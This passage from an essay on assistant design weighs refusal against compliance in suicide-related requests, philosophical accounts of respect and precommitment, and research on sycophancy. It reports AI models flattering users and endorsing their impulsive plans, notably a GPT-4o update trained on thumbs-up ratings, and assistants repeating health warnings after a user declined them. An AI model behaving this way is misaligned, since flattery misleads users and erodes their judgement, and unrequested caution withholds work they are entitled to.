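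More suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers one in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations too, and the number of suits is weak evidence of how often such deaths happen or how many people a chatbot has talked out of suicide.

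### Three ways to answer Tom

An assistant could give Tom the information without comment. It could refuse and give him a crisis line number. Or it could tell him plainly that it won't help him die, and keep talking. Each reply depends on an assumption about him.

| Reply | What has to be true of Tom | What happens if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Silent compliance | He has settled on dying and understands his alternatives | He acts on a wish that might have passed by morning |
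| Refusal with a crisis number | He is willing to call a stranger | He closes the window and is alone again |
| Staying in conversation and declining to help him die | He is undecided, or at least willing to talk | He may come to rely on the assistant instead of people who could be with him |

Silent compliance assumes the most about Tom, and the assistant can check almost none of those assumptions. As with the question about fasting, the maker is choosing one policy for everyone who sends a message like his, and here the harm is death. Declining also harms some of these people, who are in lasting pain and live where the law offers them no help. For them, a delay can mean weeks or years of suffering. But they can still act later if they are refused tonight, while someone who dies during a crisis can't reconsider.

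Refusing and giving a crisis line number is a better response than its reputation suggests. Gould and colleagues (2007) found that suicidal callers to American crisis lines felt less intent to die by the end of the call, though without a comparison group it is hard to say how much the call helped. But many people won't call. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT pointed Adam Raine towards help more than 100 times. The number also won't help Tom if he has just called it and waited 20 minutes, and a refusal that ends the conversation may confirm his belief that nobody wants to hear from him.

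Staying in the conversation best fits the evidence on ambivalence. The assistant could ask what happened tonight, whether he is in immediate danger, and whether someone could come over or stay on the phone. Asking directly about suicide seems to be safe. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found none in which it significantly increased suicidal thoughts. Deisenhammer and colleagues think it is better to ask once too often than once too rarely. Their patients had mostly been in touch with family, partners or friends, and rarely with professionals, so asking "Is there anyone you could ring?" may be as useful as any referral.

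This reply also works fairly well if the assistant has misjudged Tom. If he is more like Helen, with an illness and a wish he has held for a year, he can say so, and the conversation can turn to his doctor and the law. If he was never in danger and only needed to say something terrible out loud, he has lost very little.

Its weakness, as the Raines allege, is that a patient, always available assistant could become the only one a user talks to. OpenAI estimates that another 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI, the model says it is there to add to what people give the user, then asks what makes talking to it easier. That question could lead the user back to other people or just keep the user chatting with the model. OpenAI's scores don't show which is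 more common, because they measure the replies and not what users did next.

Tom can still have some say over how the conversation goes. If he asks the assistant to stop repeating the crisis number, it can do so and keep asking about his night, while declining to give him the information he first asked for.

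## Can doing what someone asks count as respect?

If a user asks an assistant to stop repeating a crisis line's number, stopping seems respectful. Defenders of permissive design would say that doing what people ask is always respectful, and that an assistant that declines, cautions or argues fails to treat them as adults. Whether they are right depends on what respect is.

### Two kinds of respect

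In 1977, the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect, and many philosophers now treat his distinction as the basic one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003). Appraisal respect means thinking highly of someone's character or conduct, so people earn it and can lose it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding how to act. A judge is due one form of it for being a judge, and on most modern views everyone is due the basic form just for being a person.

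A chatbot that calls a user's business plan brilliant is offering something like appraisal respect. If it calls everyone's plan brilliant, its praise is worth no more than a reference from an employer who recommends everybody. The case for permissive design depends on recognition respect, which means that what the user says should carry weight because he has his own life to run, even if his plan is bad.

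Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, also contrasts respecting a person with caring about their welfare. Parents may make a small child eat her vegetables. But suppose their daughter is middle-aged and has come home to stay, and they conclude that she would be better off eating her broccoli, even considering how much she values making her own choices. Darwall thinks pressing her to eat it would be disrespectful even if they were right about her health, because the decision is hers. He thinks even urging her over her protests would be objectionable.

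This supports a common complaint about ordinary assistants. Someone asks how to cook a steak and gets a paragraph about saturated fat. She says she doesn't want health advice, and the assistant gives her another paragraph of it. She is in much the same position as the daughter, and her complaint holds even if the advice is kind and accurate.

### Whose decision is it?

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) explains how someone can do what a person wants, because he wants it, and still disrespect him. In his example, Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube. He understands the operation and refuses it. One doctor accepts this because the decision is Bob's. A second doctor weighs his refusal against the medical benefits, concludes that on balance he is better off having his way, and tells him she has decided against surgery. Bob could fairly answer that the decision wasn't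 hers.

In Groll's terms, the first doctor treats Bob's will as "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles the matter and makes her opinion of what is good for him irrelevant. Van Oosterum, another philosopher, calls this kind of account "exclusionary", because it excludes some reasons from the decision instead of outweighing them. The second doctor treats Bob's will as "substantially decisive", meaning that it is one consideration that happens to outweigh the others. Groll thinks weighing is appropriate for a patient like Carl, who is too confused to decide about the tube. Carl's distress at being operated on may be reason enough not to operate, but it matters as part of what is good for him.

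So we can't tell from an assistant's replies alone whether its compliance is respectful. A company might make its assistant comply because users have the right to decide, because it has calculated that compliance makes them happier, or because refusals lose subscribers. The user gets the same steak recipe in all three cases, but only the first reason counts as respect in Groll's sense.

Groll also limits what a person's will can settle. Wanting $100 from someone else's wallet doesn't give a person a claim to it, even if the money would do them good. As with the woman with the ulcer, Bob's right to refuse surgery doesn't give him a right to demand it. His doctor may also try to change his mind, though Darwall's daughter example suggests that the doctor should stop if Bob tells her to.

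Often a user hasn't said what she wants, and the assistant has to guess. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks when it matters that someone would have agreed. He separates two concerns, one of which is sovereignty, or having the last word on matters that are one's own. If Enoch asks for the salt and his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health, she can't justify this by saying that he would have chosen differently if he had thought harder, because the decision is his and he has already made it.

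The other concern is non-alienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments. Enoch imagines two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion. Both would have refused it if awake, one because he is afraid of needles and the other because of her religion. Enoch thinks it is fine to treat the first, who doesn't identify with his fear and may wish to be rid of it. Treating the second is more troubling, because it goes against a commitment central to who she is. Hypothetical consent can therefore matter when nobody has made an actual decision.

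This suggests that an assistant should correct the spelling in a user's letter if she hasn't mentioned it, since she would almost certainly agree. If she has told it to leave the spelling alone, it should do so, even if she would have said otherwise on reflection.

### The case that deference is respect

Together, these accounts give defenders of permissive design a better argument than the claim that their assistant has no values. Most requests concern people's own essays, meals, bodies and free time. People should have the final say on such matters, and an assistant that complies gives it to them without asking for a reason. Having to explain to a stranger why you want to know how long cannabis stays in the blood is a little humiliating, even if the stranger then answers.

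A permissive assistant also treats people more equally than human helpers often do. Receptionists, bank clerks and doctors tend to listen more readily to a confident lawyer than to a cleaner who is unsure of her English. The assistant does what either asks. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, distinguishes an older, hierarchical respect from egalitarian respect, which he credits mainly to the Enlightenment and especially to Kant. A defender could say that permissive assistants give everyone the deference people once reserved for their superiors.

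That idea confuses deference to rank with respect between equals. A duke's footman deferred to him because of his rank, and the footman's obedience would still not be respect between equals if everybody had a footman.

### Obeying anyone about anything

One objection is that a system that would obey anyone about anything doesn't show respect by obeying, because it isn't responding to the particular person asking. If a thief picks up the cleaner's phone and asks for a summary of her private messages, a fully permissive assistant obeys him as readily as it obeyed her.

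The part of this objection about obeying "anyone" is weaker than it looks, because recognition respect is supposed to be the same for everybody. Bob's doctor should accept a refusal of treatment from any patient who is competent to decide, including one she dislikes. It would be worse if her respect for Bob depended on finding him impressive.

The part about obeying on "anything" is harder to answer. The doctor accepts Bob's refusal because it is about his own body. She wouldn't cancel his neighbour's operation if he told her to, so her deference depends on what kind of decision it is and whose it is. If an assistant helps the cleaner write to her landlord, then helps the thief read her messages, and treats both requests the same way, it is following instructions whether or not the person has the right to give them, rather than deferring to the cleaner's authority over her own affairs.

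A defender could limit the claim to requests that affect only the user. The assistant would then need a way to identify those requests and a reason to decline the others. That design is sensible but no longer fully permissive.

### Could the respect be the designer's?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes respect as mere behaviour, as when a driver respects the speed limit, from respect as an attitude. Behaviour expresses the attitude only if it comes from acknowledging that the other person is owed such treatment. A teenager who is polite to his friend's parents just to borrow their car, for example, is manipulating them. An assistant may have no attitudes at all. If it acknowledges nothing, its compliance is closer to the driver's respect for the speed limit than to an attitude of respect for the user.

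Laws and institutions have no attitudes either, but they can still express respect, as a law against torture does, or disrespect, as slavery did. A postal service that delivers everyone's letters unopened arguably respects the people who write them, though its sorting machines feel nothing. The respect comes from the people who decided that letters are private and designed the service that way. A maker of assistants could make a similar decision, and Hartford's belief that a model should answer its owner without arguing may be sincere respect of this kind.

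This seems to me the most promising version of the argument, but it also makes the designer responsible for how the design affects people. The designer never meets the cleaner, but can foresee that thieves will steal phones and that some users will misunderstand their own requests. A postal service that respected its customers would also want their letters to reach the right house. If a designer knows that most users would want a warning about chlorine gas and omits it to avoid seeming preachy, it is hard to call that respect for those users.

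### Reasons, disagreement and servility

People also show respect by arguing. Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition hold that respecting people means treating them as persons to reason with, not as instruments or obstacles. A colleague who explains why the third chapter of your draft fails has taken you more seriously than one who simply approves it. On this view, an assistant that never disagrees withholds something respect often includes.

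The defender can reasonably reply that the user didn't ask for criticism. Unrequested criticism from a stranger is often rude, and Darwall's daughter doesn't need to hear more about broccoli. But offering one relevant reason once leaves the decision with the user, as the sentence about the gasp reflex left it with Ruth. If the user then says "just do it", she has heard the reason and rejected it, and the assistant should normally do as she says if the decision is hers to make.

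The abstract of *autonomy respect and joint deliberation* raises a further difficulty. Liberals usually think that respecting people means accepting the values they hold autonomously, even values one thinks are mistaken. But how autonomously a person holds her values depends partly on her dealings with others. An assistant she consults every day may affect this too. If it agrees with whatever she says, it can't treat her later opinions as independent of its influence.

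This matters most for people who already think too little of themselves. Hill (2012), in *Servility and self-respect*, an essay first published in 1973, asks whether servility can be as much a vice as arrogance. One of his examples is a wife who defers to her husband in everything. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) restates his original answer that such people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they don't know they have them or because they value them too little. Giving way is not servile in itself, since a woman who lets her husband choose the holiday because he cares more about it may still know that she is his equal.

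Suppose Anna's flatmate has broken her laptop, and she asks an assistant to write him a grovelling apology for leaving it on the table. A permissive assistant does what she asks on a matter that is hers to decide, but it also helps her express a mistaken view of what she owes him. A friend would probably say, "You don't owe him an apology. Do you still want to send one?" The friend disagrees with Anna because they see her as her flatmate's equal.

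Hill sees that criticising Anna is difficult, because if she gives up only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain. She may also have reasons she hasn't mentioned, such as a flatmate with a temper and a lease that runs until June. So the assistant should write the apology if she still wants it after one question.

People sometimes call obedient assistants servile too. An assistant can be servile in Hill's sense only if it has rights that it undervalues, and it is doubtful that it has any. But the comparison helps explain why total deference makes poor company, since someone who always agrees with you gives you no evidence that you are right.

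### "Ignore that"

At nine in the morning, Sean writes to his assistant, "Do not help me gamble tonight, whatever I say." At eleven that night, he writes, "Ignore that", and asks which betting site has the best odds on a football match in Brazil.

Suppose the assistant's only rule is to do what its user says he wants:

1. In the morning, Sean said he wanted no help with gambling tonight.
2. At night, he said he wanted help with gambling tonight.
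3. So the rule requires the assistant both to help him and not to help him.

Each message is an instruction to disregard the other, so reading them more closely doesn't settle which one the assistant should follow. A defender will say that the second message cancelled the first. Later instructions usually do replace earlier ones, but that rule is an additional principle about which wishes count, and Sean's morning message was an attempt to suspend it.

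Philosophers call this the Ulysses problem. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. When he begged, the crew had to choose between his earlier order and his new one.

The simplest principle is to obey the latest wish. OpenAI's Model Spec generally works this way: if two instructions from the same user conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. This rule lets people change their minds without explaining themselves, and it requires no judgement about Sean's state of mind. But it also means that "whatever I say" has no effect, so Sean can't bind himself, and Miriam couldn't arrange to be refused in a weak moment.

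Another principle is to obey the wish Sean has thought through. That fits Enoch's concern with non-alienation, if Sean sees the urge to bet as something that happens to him and the morning resolution as his own. But Enoch also discusses a devout man who, facing death, gives in and asks for the transfusion his religion forbids. Enoch thinks it is clear that the doctors should give it to him, perhaps because he has the last word about his own body. So a deeper commitment doesn't always override a present request. The assistant would also have to judge from a few lines of text which of Sean's wishes is the considered one.

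The last principle is to honour the precommitment, because Sean made it for exactly this situation. Sovereignty doesn't obviously rule this out. Suppose Enoch had told his daughter at breakfast not to pass him the salt at dinner, however much he insisted. If he then asked for it at dinner, she would have two actual decisions from him, both about his own food. The principle that he has the last word doesn't settle which one she should follow.

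The three principles give different results depending on what has happened to Sean by eleven o'clock:

| What has happened | Latest wish | Considered wish | Precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has lost £300 and is frantic to win it back | Helps him bet | Declines | Declines |
| He has lost £300 and hides it by writing calmly | Helps him bet | Probably helps him by mistake | Declines |
| He is relaxed and wants to join friends in a £2 sweepstake | Helps him bet | Helps him, if it can tell | Declines, and spoils a harmless evening |

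None of them is right every time. Groll's point about refusing and demanding gives some reason to favour the morning message, since Sean was refusing help then and is demanding it at night. If the assistant declines, he can still open a betting site himself, so declining restricts him much less than the crew restricted Ulysses. But nobody would want an assistant that enforced every resolution they typed.

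Existing commitment schemes deal with this by having people choose the restriction deliberately. GAMSTOP bars people in Britain from licensed online gambling sites at their own request. They choose a period of six months, a year or five years, and can't cancel early. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a savings account in the Philippines that customers could not withdraw from until they reached a date or savings target they had set. Of the 710 bank clients offered the account, 28% opened one. A year later, average savings across all 710 had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group. So some people want to bind themselves and do better by their own standard when they can, though most decline the offer.

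An assistant could ask Sean in the morning, "If you change your mind tonight, should I still say no?" His answer would decide which principle applies to him, so the maker wouldn't have to choose one for everybody. But only an assistant that can refuse can offer him that choice.

### What agreement does to people

If the assistant had found the odds for Sean and then asked him for a rating, he would probably have given it a thumbs-up. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the rewards that had limited sycophancy. Users in a small trial had seemed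 to like the new model. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common such agreement is and what effects it has. Across 11 leading models, assistants endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Even when the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

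They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one of them, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable model or one that challenged them more readily. Those who talked to the agreeable model were more convinced afterwards that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured people's intentions just after a single conversation, so we don't know whether fewer of them actually apologised.

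Political opinions seem to respond similarly. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk with chatbots about subjects such as gun control. Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeing ones as highly biased. If that is typical, users may see an assistant as neutral partly because it agrees with them.

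An assistant can have this effect without flattering anyone or stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the hidden rule behind some number sequences, with an AI supplying further examples. An ordinary model tended to supply examples that fitted the rule the person had already guessed. People who got examples chosen at random from those that fitted the true rule were five times as likely to discover it as the ordinary model's users. The ordinary model's users did about as badly as people whose model had instructions to be sycophantic, and they were also too confident in their wrong answers.

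These experiments tested agreement rather than compliance. An assistant could write Anna's apology without telling her that it is a good idea, and could answer honestly if she asked whether it was. The results therefore count against permissive assistants only to the extent that those assistants also agree too readily. Ko's uncensored copy of Bolt answered yes more often than the original, to both sides of the argument about Taiwan. But ordinary assistants also agree too readily, as the results for the 11 leading models show, so keeping the refusals doesn't fix the problem.

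Defenders of permissive design can point out that people rated the agreeable replies highly, and it may seem disrespectful to tell people that they shouldn't like a reply. The ratings are evidence that people enjoyed the conversation and would come back, and someone who wants comfort after a bad day isn't making a mistake. But the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment who rated the agreeable model highly did so without seeing what the other model would have told them about the same quarrel, or knowing how the quarrel would turn out.

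Ratings can also change once people have acted on the advice. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential for distortion. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. But ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept rating the assistant highly.
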